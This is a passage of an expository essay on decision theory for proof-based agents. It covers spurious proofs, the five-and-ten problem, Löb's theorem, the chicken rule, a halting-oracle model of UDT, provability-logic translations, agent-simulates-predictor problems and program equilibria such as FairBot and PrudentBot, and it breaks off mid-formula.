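The lopsided code acts on proofs in favour of the five and treats the ten as a default, but spurious proofs can arise without this asymmetry. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), constructed a case in which the agent treats all its actions alike in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. "UDT" is updateless decision theory, which his proof-searching agents were meant to formalise. He credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs were a problem for UDT.

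In this version, a program called Q gives the agent, A, a proof, so A does not search for one itself. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, A takes that action. Otherwise, A chooses an action in some other way. The world, U, gives 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action.

```
U():
    if A(Q())==1, return 5
    otherwise return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof that, for some a and u,
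        "A(Q())==a implies U()==u, and
         A(Q())!=a implies U()<=u":
        return a
    otherwise decide some other way
```

Slepnev first tried giving A a fixed proof P. But P would have to describe what A does when given P, so P would have to contain its own full text and more. Having Q produce the proof avoids this problem, because the proof can refer to its source by the short name Q().

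Let X now be "A(Q())==1 implies U()==5, and A(Q())!=1 implies U()<=5". Q searches all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then gives it to A. Suppose X has a proof. Then Q finds it, A verifies it and returns 1, and U() returns 5. This makes the first half of X true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. This reasoning can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem X has a proof. A therefore takes action 1 and gets 5 when it could have gotten 10.

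A would also have acted on a proof in favour of action 2, but Q never gives it one. Nesov argues in the comments that Q is dangerous because it rejects natural proofs and keeps searching until it finds a spurious one, and because the agent acts on what Q finds. An ordinary proof search accepts whatever proof it finds. He adds that such a program can argue you into doing anything if you take it seriously. Checking that each argument is valid doesn't protect you if someone else chooses which valid arguments you see.

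Slepnev also worried that a proof search could behave like Q by accident. Suppose the world performs a long calculation before paying out the 10. A natural proof that action 2 is best has to establish the result of that calculation, so it is long too. The spurious proof in favour of action 1 doesn't need that result, only the fact that the agent takes action 1, so its length stays about the same. A search that tries the easiest proofs first may then find the spurious one first. If the long calculation ended in a payment of 0 instead of 10, the agent might take the right action because of a spurious proof.

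### Short proofs, faulty hardware and true statements

A natural repair is to have the agent search the shortest proofs first and act on the first one that favours any action. In the plain five-and-ten problem the natural proof is very short, so the agent should take the ten. Slepnev's long calculation suggests that this repair may not work in more complicated worlds, but it doesn't prove that such an agent will fail. The Löb argument works only if the agent acts on X whenever X has a proof, and an agent that stops at the first proof it finds might find a different one first. Another commenter asked whether one could always rewrite the world so that a particular spurious proof came first. Slepnev did not know, and he found gaps in several attempted constructions.

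*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a clearer case against Garrabrant's suggestion that short proofs might identify the real consequences of an action. In its example, the agent receives 5 for action 2. For action 1, it receives 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that this yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

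Peano arithmetic is presumably consistent, so one would say that action 1 would have paid 10. But Peano arithmetic proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. The proof, inside Peano arithmetic, is by contradiction. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Then Peano arithmetic is consistent, by the world's code, and the agent's search succeeded, by the agent's code. Since the search succeeded, Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 yields 10. Peano arithmetic also proves that the search succeeded, so it proves that the agent takes action 1, that the world pays 10 and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

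If the agent's search has a length limit, Peano arithmetic also proves that action 1 yields 10, because running the agent shows that it takes action 2, and the false premise that it takes action 1 implies anything. That proof must be longer than the limit, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The length of the misleading proof grows only with the logarithm of the limit, so when the limit is high, the proof is far shorter than the limit. The post attributes the problem to reasoning backwards from the action to the proof search that must have caused it. Pearl's do-operation prevents this in a causal graph, but nobody has a good equivalent for proofs.

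Another repair uses the fact that real hardware sometimes fails. If the agent always has some chance of taking the ten by accident, it can no longer refute the premise "the agent takes the ten", so it can compare expected utilities conditional on each action. Besides the drawback shown by the cosmic-ray example, Slepnev points out a problem with copies. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent normally takes one box, and that the agent and the predictor's copy of it each have a small, independent chance of a fault that reverses the answer. When the agent takes both boxes, the copy has almost always worked properly, so the agent almost always gets $1,001,000. Taking both boxes then looks better, as it does to a causal agent. A single fault that affected both the agent and its copy would remove this problem, but only because the modeller had told the agent where its copies are.

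A reader of *pitfalls with proofs*, an introductory post on the subject, asked whether it would help if proving that a robot will take an action made it take that action only 99.9% of the time. According to the reply, this can block the Löb argument, but it faces an objection that Demski raised when discussing a similar repair. An agent normally does better by bringing its beliefs closer to what logic proves, since otherwise others can sell it bets it is sure to lose. If only the gap between its beliefs and logic protects it from a bad decision, improving its beliefs will bring the bad decision back. Random exploration, which some learning agents use, also keeps the probabilities of actions above zero.

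A third idea is to drop proofs and judge the agent's source of information by how often it is right. An agent will often need probabilities anyway, because it can't prove exactly what its actions will yield. It could ask a function for the probability of each statement "if I do A, the utility is U" and calculate expected utilities from the answers. Fallenstein once thought one could choose a good function by penalising any probability it gave to false statements, but then described a counterexample in the comments on Slepnev's 2010 post:

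```python
def world():
    return 1_000 if agent() == 1 else 5
```

Suppose the function assigns 99% probability to "agent()==1 implies world()==1" and to "agent()==2 implies world()==5". The agent concludes that action 2 is better, takes it and gets 5. Both statements are now true, the first because its premise is false and the second because its premise and conclusion are both true. The function would pass a test of truthfulness, but by following it the agent gets 995 less than it could have.

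Slepnev's 2010 agent would do well in this world, because it can read the code and prove that action 1 yields 1,000. It is protected by searching exhaustively for provable statements and picking the one with the highest utility. Relying on a statement that is merely true, or even, as Q shows, on one with a valid proof, would not be enough to protect it.

Extending the same protection to uncertain cases is difficult. One commenter proposed proving statements of the form "if Y holds and I do A, the utility is U", where Y is an unproved assumption, and giving more weight to statements with shorter assumptions. Slepnev replied that Y could simply be "false", which implies any utility.

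*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests avoiding impossible premises. The agent numbers its decisions. For each action available at a decision, it considers a copy of itself that takes that action on reaching the decision with that number, and it picks the action whose copy provably does best. This works for the five and the ten, because supposing that a different program takes the ten leads to no contradiction. A commenter observed that the proposal again separates the decision process cleanly from the rest of the world. In Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, changing the agent but not the predictor, which is written differently, would again make taking both boxes look better.

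### Alternatives the agent never takes

Slepnev's model shows that a deterministic agent with perfect knowledge of its own code can compare several actions, even though all but one of them are logically impossible. The agent doesn't need to be uncertain about its hardware, as long as it decides before it could prove what it will do. In this sense, it has a workable notion of what it "could" do.

The model does not show that the agent is right about the actions it rejects. Suppose the agent proves that action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 1,000. As Fallenstein observed, Slepnev's argument guarantees that the agent will take action 2 and get 1,000, but not that it would have got 5 by taking action 1. The only clear meaning the claim about action 1 has in the model is that the search found such a theorem. Fallenstein did not expect this to cause trouble for the 2010 agent in worlds simple enough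 for the proofs to fit within the search limit. In those worlds, anyone can check the theorem by replacing the agent with a constant.

Soares and Fallenstein show that the success of the search depends heavily on whether it is evaluating its own options. Their version has no length limit. It considers the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, looks for a policy that provably leads to it, returning the first it finds. This works when the search evaluates its own options. If Peano arithmetic could prove that the search would not return some policy, that policy would provably lead to the best outcome, and the search would return it, contradicting the proof. Peano arithmetic therefore can't prove this if it is consistent. The argument is related to the chicken rule, which tells an agent to immediately take any action it can prove it will not take.

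But suppose the search is applied to a different program, whose only instruction is to return "Low". The payoff is 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. Peano arithmetic easily proves that the program does not return Medium, so "it returns Medium" implies anything, including that the payoff is 3. The search may therefore identify Medium as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether such a program counts as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would.

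## An agent with a halting oracle, and its translation into provability logic

Slepnev's 2010 agent stops searching at a fixed proof length. Nothing in the world program determines that length, and he regarded it as an arbitrary constant. But an agent with no limit that acts on the first proof it finds may stop at a spurious proof. In December 2011, he and Nesov used a different way to remove the limit in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

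A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers, for any program, whether the program ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. The oracle can also tell whether a formal system S proves a given sentence. One writes a program that checks every proof in S and halts if it finds a proof of that sentence, then asks the oracle whether the program halts. The agent uses the oracle only for such questions:

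```
agent():
    for each action a:
        if S proves "agent() != a", return a
    for each action a:
        find a number u such that
            S proves "agent()==a implies world()==u"
        if there is none, give up
    return the action with the highest u
```

The first loop is the chicken rule, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. If S proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes that action, whatever its utility. Nesov had formulated the rule that April as an instruction to perform at once any action that implies an absurdity. If S is sound, the rule never applies, but it matters because it ensures that S has no proof that the agent will not take some action, since taking the action would make the proved statement false.

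### Newcomb's problem with the oracle

In one example, the world program calls `agent()` both to fill the opaque box and to determine the payout, where a return value of 1 means taking one box and 2 means taking both. The agent takes one box, and the proof needs two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** S proves that agent()==1 implies world()==1000000, and that agent()==2 implies world()==1000.

These are the two theorems that the 2010 agent recorded, and S can derive both from the world's code without looking at the agent's.

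**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other utility for either action.

Suppose S proves that agent()==1 implies world()==42. By Lemma 1, agent()==1 also implies world()==1000000. The world cannot return both numbers, so S proves agent()!=1. By the chicken rule, the agent then returns an action that S has proved it does not return, so S is not sound. The same argument works for action 2 and for any other wrong number.

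The agent therefore gets through the first loop without acting, finds that one box yields 1,000,000 and two boxes yield 1,000, and takes one box. The same proof shows that it cooperates with its twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also takes the ten in the five-and-ten problem. A proof that taking the ten yields nothing would imply that the agent doesn't take the ten, and the chicken rule would then make the agent take it.

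Only Lemma 2 uses soundness, and consistency would not be enough. Slepnev's post originally claimed that a wrong utility would make S inconsistent, but he changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. For example, let S be Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This system is consistent, but because an inconsistent system proves everything, S proves that every sentence has a proof, including the one that would trigger the chicken rule for action 1. If the agent checks action 1 first, S proves that the agent takes one box, and therefore that it does not take two. The oracle reports only real proofs, so it finds no proof that the agent does not take one box, but it finds the proof that the agent does not take two. The agent therefore takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

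S cannot prove Lemma 2's conclusion about itself, because the conclusion implies that there is a sentence S does not prove, which is equivalent to S being consistent. An observer who trusts S can work out that the agent takes one box, but the agent's own proof system cannot prove it.

### What the oracle buys and what it costs

The model defines the best action relative to a formal system S. If S proves a utility for every action, the agent takes the action with the highest proven utility. The agent and the world are still deterministic, but S cannot prove what the agent will do. Like the 2010 agent, this one uses proofs to find its copies.

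Nesov at first thought the chicken rule had wider significance. Because S never proves that the agent will not take action *a*, one can add "agent()==*a*" to S without contradiction. This yields a consistent theory of what follows from each action, including the ones the agent rejects. He later found the construction less interesting than he had hoped. One could get much the same result by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S cannot analyse, but this requires finding every instance of the agent, which is the hard part of the problem.

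Demski and Garrabrant connect the rule with exploration in learning agents, which occasionally try an action that looks worse to find out what it does. They suggest making an agent explore by having it take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. Exploring this way sometimes gives a learning agent a worse outcome, but the rule never harms an oracle agent whose S is sound.

An obvious drawback is that nobody can run the agent. Soares and Fallenstein think this is excusable in a similar proof-based agent, because they intend the algorithm as a definition of choosing the best policy, not as a practical method. They worry more about worlds that involve chance, and about worlds where Peano arithmetic is too weak to prove what the agent needs.

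The agent's other weakness is that it gives up if even one action has no provable utility. This happens if an action's payoff depends on an arithmetical statement that S can neither prove nor disprove, even assuming that the agent takes that action. Slepnev expected such worlds to arise often in games between players with different payoffs or different programs. A reader proposed assigning the value 0 to any action without a provable utility. Slepnev agreed that this agent would also solve the examples but was not comfortable calling it optimal. For example, it would prefer a provable payoff of $1 to a payoff of a million that it could not prove.

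### Worlds and agents as lists of formulas

The agent consults the oracle only about what is provable, which is the subject of provability logic, or GL (after Gödel and Löb). GL's language has letters that stand for sentences, the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and the symbol □, which means "it is provable that". It has no numbers or programs. If a formula contains no letters, GL proves it exactly when Peano arithmetic proves its translation, and a computer can decide which formulas GL proves. Fallenstein used this to translate the whole model into GL, so a computer can work out what the uncomputable agent would do, as long as the decision problem can be expressed in GL.

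An agent with *m* actions becomes a list of formulas A₁, …, Aₘ, where Aᵢ means that the agent takes action *i*. A world with *n* outcomes becomes a list U₁, …, Uₙ, ordered from the best outcome to the worst. GL must prove that exactly one formula in each list is true. A decision problem P is a list of world formulas with slots for the agent's formulas, and a decision theory T is a list of agent formulas with slots for the world's formulas.

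The world may run the agent, so the agent's action can appear anywhere in P. If the agent also ran the world, the two would call each other forever. The agent can therefore only prove things about the world, so the world's outcomes can appear in T only inside □. Fallenstein calls such a T a modal decision theory.

Combining T and P gives A ↔ T(P(A)), which defines the agent's action in terms of itself. Self-referential definitions can allow no consistent truth value, as in "this sentence is false", or more than one, as in "this sentence is true". The fixed-point theorem of provability logic rules out both problems when the self-reference is inside □. If every occurrence of the letter *a* in F(*a*) is inside □, there is a formula φ without *a* such that GL proves φ ↔ F(φ), and any two such formulas are provably equivalent. The theorem applies here because the world appears in T only inside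 □, so the agent appears in T(P(A)) only inside □.

Calculating truth values in stages, numbered from 0, shows why there is only one solution. □X is true at a stage exactly when X is true at every earlier stage. No stage comes before stage 0, so every formula of the form □X is true there, including "0 = 1 is provable". These values determine the agent's action at stage 0, and with it the outcome. The results at stage 0 then determine the action and outcome at stage 1, and so on, so each stage has only one possible action and outcome.

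The truth value of every formula without letters eventually stops changing from stage to stage, and the value it settles on is the formula's actual truth value. GL proves the formula if it is true at all stages. Stage 0 corresponds to the case where Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction, and therefore everything. This is presumably not the actual case, but it cannot be ruled out within Peano arithmetic, so the agent's proofs have to cover it.

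### Ten or five, by hand

Suppose the world pays 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. A simple agent takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves that this yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Write *a* for "the agent takes action 1" and *u* for "the world pays 10". The two programs become

- *a* ↔ □(*a* → *u*)
- *u* ↔ *a*

Substituting the second line into the first gives *a* ↔ □(*a* → *a*). Peano arithmetic proves *a* → *a*, which is a tautology, so *a* is true. The agent therefore takes action 1 and gets 10.

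Now let the world pay 10 for action 2 instead, so that *u* ↔ ¬*a*, where ¬ means "not". The agent's formula becomes *a* ↔ □(*a* → ¬*a*). Since "*a* implies not *a*" is equivalent to "not *a*", this simplifies to *a* ↔ □¬*a*, and the stages are as follows:

| Stage | □¬*a* | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true, as there are no earlier stages | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | false, as *a* is true at stage 0 | 2 | 10 |
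| 2 and later | false, for the same reason | 2 | 10 |

The agent takes action 1 only at stage 0, so *a* is equivalent to □⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction. In other words, the agent takes action 1 if and only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic is presumably consistent, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 10 again.

When there are more actions and outcomes, the agent uses Soares and Fallenstein's search, which goes from the best outcome to the worst, and takes a default action if the search finds nothing. This search has the chicken rule built in, with one harmless exception. When the agent has already found another action that provably leads to the best outcome, Peano arithmetic may be able to prove which action the agent takes, along with theorems about the other actions that are true only because their premises are false.

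### Enough axioms for any fair problem

In an extensional problem, agents that take the same action get the same outcome. In the translation, a problem is provably extensional if GL proves (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)), where a and b are the action lists of two agents. This holds for any world that only runs the agent and does not depend on what is provable about it. An extensional problem is equivalent to a table that assigns an outcome to each action, but the table can be hard to work out from the world's formulas.

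For every provably extensional problem, there is a true formula φ such that an agent searching for proofs in Peano arithmetic plus φ gets the best outcome any agent could get. The proof takes φ to be the table.

1. By extensionality, the enlarged system proves what each action leads to.
2. Let *j* be the best outcome in the table and *i* an action that leads to it. When the search reaches *j*, it can find the theorem that *i* leads to *j*.
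3. Suppose the search stops before it finds that theorem, because it has proved that some action *k* leads to an outcome at least as good. The agent then takes *k*. The enlarged system is sound, so the promised outcome really occurs. Since no action leads to anything better than *j*, that outcome is *j*.

This proof gives the agent the answer as an axiom, which makes the result look less impressive. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* uses a weaker assumption. It shows that on a provably extensional problem, the agent does at least as well as any rival modal decision theory if the agent's proof system can prove which action the rival takes and which outcome it gets. By extensionality, the agent can then prove that taking the same action would lead to the same outcome. Since the agent searches from the best outcome down, it either takes that action or has already found one with an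 outcome at least as good.

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that the extra axioms need not mention the decision problem. Consistency statements of the form ¬□ⁿ⊥ are enough, where □ⁿ means □ written *n* times. For *n* = 1 the statement means that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and for *n* = 2 it means that Peano arithmetic does not prove its own inconsistency. In the staged calculation, ¬□ⁿ⊥ is false at the first *n* stages and true from stage *n* on, so a proof that uses it as an axiom does not have to cover the first *n* stages. Every entry in the table settles at some stage, so a large enough *n* lets the agent prove the whole table. The designer only needs to know how large *n* has to be, which varies by problem. According to a comment on the post, Fallenstein checked that the result also holds for agents with an explicit chicken rule.

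### A fair problem that defeats a given agent

No single agent of this kind does best on every extensional problem. For any modal decision theory T, one can build an "evil" problem in which an agent gets 5 for doing what T would do on that same problem and 10 for doing anything else. T gets 5, while a program that always takes some other action gets 10. The fixed-point theorem ensures that T's answer is a definite formula, which can be written into the definition of the world. The payoff then depends only on the action of the agent facing the problem, so the problem is extensional.

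Let T be the simple agent from the last example. T's action always matches the one the world predicts for T, so *u* is false at every stage for T. Its formula becomes *a* ↔ □(*a* → ⊥), which is again *a* ↔ □¬*a*, so T takes action 2 by the table above. The evil world therefore gives 10 for action 1. T cannot prove this, because at stage 0 the world predicts action 1 and would give only 5 for it.

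If the agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, its proofs no longer have to cover stage 0. It proves that action 1 yields 10, takes that action and gets 10. This stronger agent has an evil problem of its own, which a still stronger agent can solve. So each fair problem has an agent strong enough to do best on it, but no agent does best on every fair problem.

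It is debatable how much the evil problems count against T. The successful rival benefits from a fact that the world's builder chose to put just beyond what T can prove, and is no wiser than T. It is also unclear whether T could have done better. A different program in T's place can get 10. But if T itself had returned the other action, the world's calculation of T's answer would have changed too, and T would still have got 5. Causal and functional decision theorists disagree about the same two comparisons in Newcomb's problem.

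### Rewards for what is provable

The positive result covers worlds that run the agent. A predictor may instead reason about the agent from outside and act on what she can prove. In the translation, this puts the agent's action inside □ in the world's formulas, and the optimality proof no longer works. Consider two worlds, each with two actions and with one good and one bad outcome:

- World 1 gives the good outcome if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes action 1.
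- World 2 gives the good outcome if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes action 2.

Each world is trivial on its own, since always taking action 1 wins in World 1 and always taking action 2 wins in World 2. But no modal decision theory wins in both. Suppose some modal decision theory T did.

1. Peano arithmetic would prove that T takes action 1 in World 1 and action 2 in World 2, and so that T acts differently in the two worlds.
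2. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, every formula that starts with □ would be true. T mentions the world only inside □, so it would act the same way in both worlds. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional.
3. From steps 1 and 2, Peano arithmetic proves that it is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, Peano arithmetic is then inconsistent. Since it is consistent, there is no such T.

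The reason is that an action is provable only if the agent takes it at every stage, including stage 0, where every proof search succeeds and T cannot distinguish the two worlds. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses the same logic for programs that read each other's code. It also identifies several obstacles to defining a best program and compares them to earlier impossibility results by the economists Luca Anderlini and David Canning.

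A single world of this type is enough to show a flaw in how the agent evaluates its alternatives. Suppose action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does not take it, in which case it pays 0. Peano arithmetic is sound, so an agent that takes action 1 will really get 10. But consider the agent that searches from the best outcome to the worst:

| Stage | Action | Payoff |
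|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and later | 2 | 5 |

At stage 0 the agent "proves" that action 1 yields 10 and takes it. Peano arithmetic also "proves" there that the agent does not take action 1, so the payoff is 0. "Action 1 yields 10" is therefore false at stage 0 and is not a theorem. At every later stage the agent takes action 2. Since the agent takes action 1 only at stage 0, where the payoff is 0, "action 1 yields 0" is a theorem, and the agent ends up with 5.

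The explicit chicken rule has the same effect. If the agent rejects an action, then in every situation consistent with S where it takes that action anyway, S "proves" that it will not. So when the agent works out what action 1 would lead to, the answer describes a situation where S "proves" a false statement. The agent still finds a definite utility for each action and has no sign that anything is wrong, unlike in the evil problems, which defeat particular agents by being hard.

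### Agent simulates predictor

A predictor may also know less than the agent does. The computer scientist Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to carry out the predictor's whole calculation. The agent then knows what is in the opaque box, and whatever it contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. The predictor can't run the agent, but she can follow this argument, so she leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. The extra computing power leaves the agent worse off, since a weaker agent that had to trust the predictor could have left with $1 million.

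*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this precise with two players that search for proofs in different systems. One has more computing power and searches all the proofs in Peano arithmetic. The other has stronger axioms but searches only proofs up to some large length N. It uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound.

| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
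|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, up to length N | Peano arithmetic, any length | one box | $1,000,000 |
| Peano arithmetic, any length | ZFC, up to length N | both boxes | $1,000 |

Both results rest on one lemma. If a program is sure to halt within a known time, ZFC has a short proof that the program returns 1 if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it returns 1. Peano arithmetic is sound, so if it proves that the program returns 1, the program does. Conversely, if the program returns 1, the steps of its run can be written out as a proof in Peano arithmetic.

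When the agent uses ZFC, it can conclude from the lemma that the prediction will match its action. The agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then for a proof that some action yields $1,000,000, and so on in descending order. It cannot prove that either action yields $1,001,000, but it can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box. The predictor finds the proof that the agent takes one box and fills the box.

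When the predictor uses ZFC, her proof search, unlike the agent's, is bounded, so the agent can run it to completion. If her answer is "one box", Peano arithmetic proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, the payoff the agent looks for first, so it takes both. If her answer is "two boxes", the best payoff the agent can prove is $1,000 for taking both, so it again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so the predictor finds a proof of two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.

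*Agent Simulates Predictor using second level oracles* obtains the same two results without any length limits, so the trouble does not come from the particular bound N. The player with more computing power now has Peano arithmetic plus every true statement of the form "all numbers have property *p*", where a computer can check *p* for any given number. The other player has a halting oracle for ZFC.

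One can argue that the agent is right to take both boxes, because its proof system cannot show that the predictor's system is consistent, and so the agent has no reason to think the predictor is accurate. The commenter who raised this point on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* was still uneasy, because the agent proves that taking one box yields nothing and does not prove that it yields a million. Proving both, or neither, would at least have been a sign of trouble.

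### Whether the problem is a fair test

The problem is not extensional, because two agents that both take one box can get different amounts. An agent that takes one box gets a million if the predictor can follow its reasoning, but she may leave the box empty if the agent's calculation is too long for her to follow. Yudkowsky and Soares defended Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds only to the agent's decision, and that defence does not apply here. The question *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* draws the same distinction, because the complexity of the agent's algorithm now affects the prediction.

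A participant in that discussion had defined three classes of fair problem for updateless decision theory: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. He considered the three basically equivalent and could not fit the agent-simulates-predictor problem into any of them. But he had also failed to define a fair class for ordinary programs, which have no oracle. The problem may fall outside the three classes because they assume away limits on computing time, and those limits are its subject.

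Another participant made the problem look fairer by repeating it. Suppose the same agent and predictor meet many times, and both know what happened in every earlier round. The predictor can then learn from the record that the agent takes one box, without following its code, so only the agent's policy matters. This works if there is a long series of similar cases, but the original problem has just one.

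Others argued that a problem, fair or not, deserves attention if something like it happens in real life. Their example was bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* repeats a game from Soares and Fallenstein's paper, in which a human plays an agent that can simulate her completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, both players receive the amount they wrote, and otherwise they get nothing. The agent knows which number *n* the human will write, and its best reply is 10 − *n*. A human who realises this writes 9, and the agent writes 1. She gets the larger share because the agent can simulate her but she cannot simulate it.

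The person who had asked the question replied that this is what dealing with other agents is like. In some games, a player who becomes too capable gives the others a reason to get rid of it. He also suspected that a decision theory could do well on such problems only by doing badly on others. Someone answered that an agent could combine two theories by first working out what kind of problem it faces and then applying the theory that suits that problem. This helps against a weaker predictor only if the predictor can follow the step in which the agent recognises the problem. Otherwise, the predictor still cannot tell that the agent will take one box.

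## Programs that read each other's code

The predictor in the agent-simulates-predictor problem receives no payoff. If two programs read each other's code and both receive payoffs, each is an agent and the other's predictor. In 1987 the economist Ken Binmore suggested that players modelled as computing machines might exchange full descriptions of themselves before a game, though he thought it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even then. Also in the 1980s, J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates in this setting. Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea into a general theory in 2004.

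A program game is built on an ordinary game. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code as input and must halt with an action. The two actions determine the payoffs. Let U₁(*p*, *q*) and U₂(*p*, *q*) be the payoffs when the first player submits *p* and the second submits *q*. The pair (*p*\*, *q*\*) is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting something else:

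- U₁(*p*\*, *q*\*) ≥ U₁(*p*, *q*\*) for every program *p*
- U₂(*p*\*, *q*\*) ≥ U₂(*p*\*, *q*) for every program *q*

This is the usual definition of a Nash equilibrium, applied to the choice of programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that ignore their input and defect form an equilibrium, just as mutual defection is an equilibrium of the ordinary game. But the program game also has equilibria in which both programs cooperate.

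### From CliqueBot to PrudentBot

CliqueBot, a program that Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz all described, cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. It uses quining to obtain its own text. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two CliqueBots get 3 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The equilibrium is fragile, because an extra comment in one copy makes both defect.

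FairBot's choice depends on its opponent's behavior rather than the exact text of its opponent's code. It cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise it defects. If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can get more than 3. Two FairBots are therefore in equilibrium if they cooperate with each other. But the definition seems to allow mutual defection too, since each FairBot cooperates only if the other provably does, and it seems just as consistent for neither proof to exist.

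Löb's theorem settles the matter. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. The programs' code gives □B → A and □A → B.
2. If "A and B" has a proof, then so do A and B separately, and by step 1 both programs cooperate. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 1 and 2, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

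Slepnev found this result first, in an unpublished draft. The derivation does not require the two programs to have the same text, so they can be written in different programming languages. According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, they can also search for proofs in different formal systems, if both systems share a part strong enough for the argument.

James Payor found a shorter proof of cooperation for programs with a slightly different rule. Let X be "both programs cooperate", and let each program cooperate if Peano arithmetic proves □X → X. The programs' code then implies □(□X → X) → X.

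1. X implies □X → X, because anything implies a true statement.
2. So if X is provable, □X → X is provable too, and the code then gives X. This establishes □X → X.
3. Step 2 is itself a proof of □X → X, so both programs find it and cooperate.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem has to construct a sentence that refers to its own provability. Payor's argument needs no such sentence.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and so gets 3 when it could have had 5. PrudentBot avoids this with a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and also that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. These are the payoffs to the program in each row:

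| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot's second test needs a stronger proof system than its first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because Peano arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Such a proof would make Peano arithmetic inconsistent, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that FairBot defects. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that axiom, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copy.

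*Robust Cooperation* proves that a test against some third program, such as DefectBot, is necessary. The result covers modal agents, whose actions depend only on what is provable about their opponents' actions. If such an agent provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return. An agent that considers only how the opponent treats it therefore can't tell FairBot from CooperateBot.

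The paper uses a deliberately silly case to challenge the idea that FairBot is virtuous for not exploiting CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make them much sicker, but it almost certainly won't, so it technically counts as a CooperateBot. Nobody thinks the patient should return the favour by infecting their friends. The case shows that some things that fit the definition of CooperateBot have no claim on us, but not that this is true of all of them.

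PrudentBot is not the best program against every opponent. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot gets 1 against it and CooperateBot gets 3. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot also fails to reach mutual cooperation with some variant of FairBot that reasons from stronger axioms.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs, so no computer can run it. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version that halts. It searches only proofs up to a fixed limit of *k* characters, and it cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.

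Two copies cooperate if *k* is large enough, even though the limit seems to rule this out. Each copy seems to need a proof that the other will find a proof that the first will find a proof, and so on, and a proof of *k* characters can't contain an infinite regress. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that about 95% of roughly 100 computer science students and faculty predicted that the search would fail.

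The reason is a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved. Let □ₙX mean "X has a proof of at most *n* characters", and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. Suppose the proof system can show that

□_f(k) *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for every *k*

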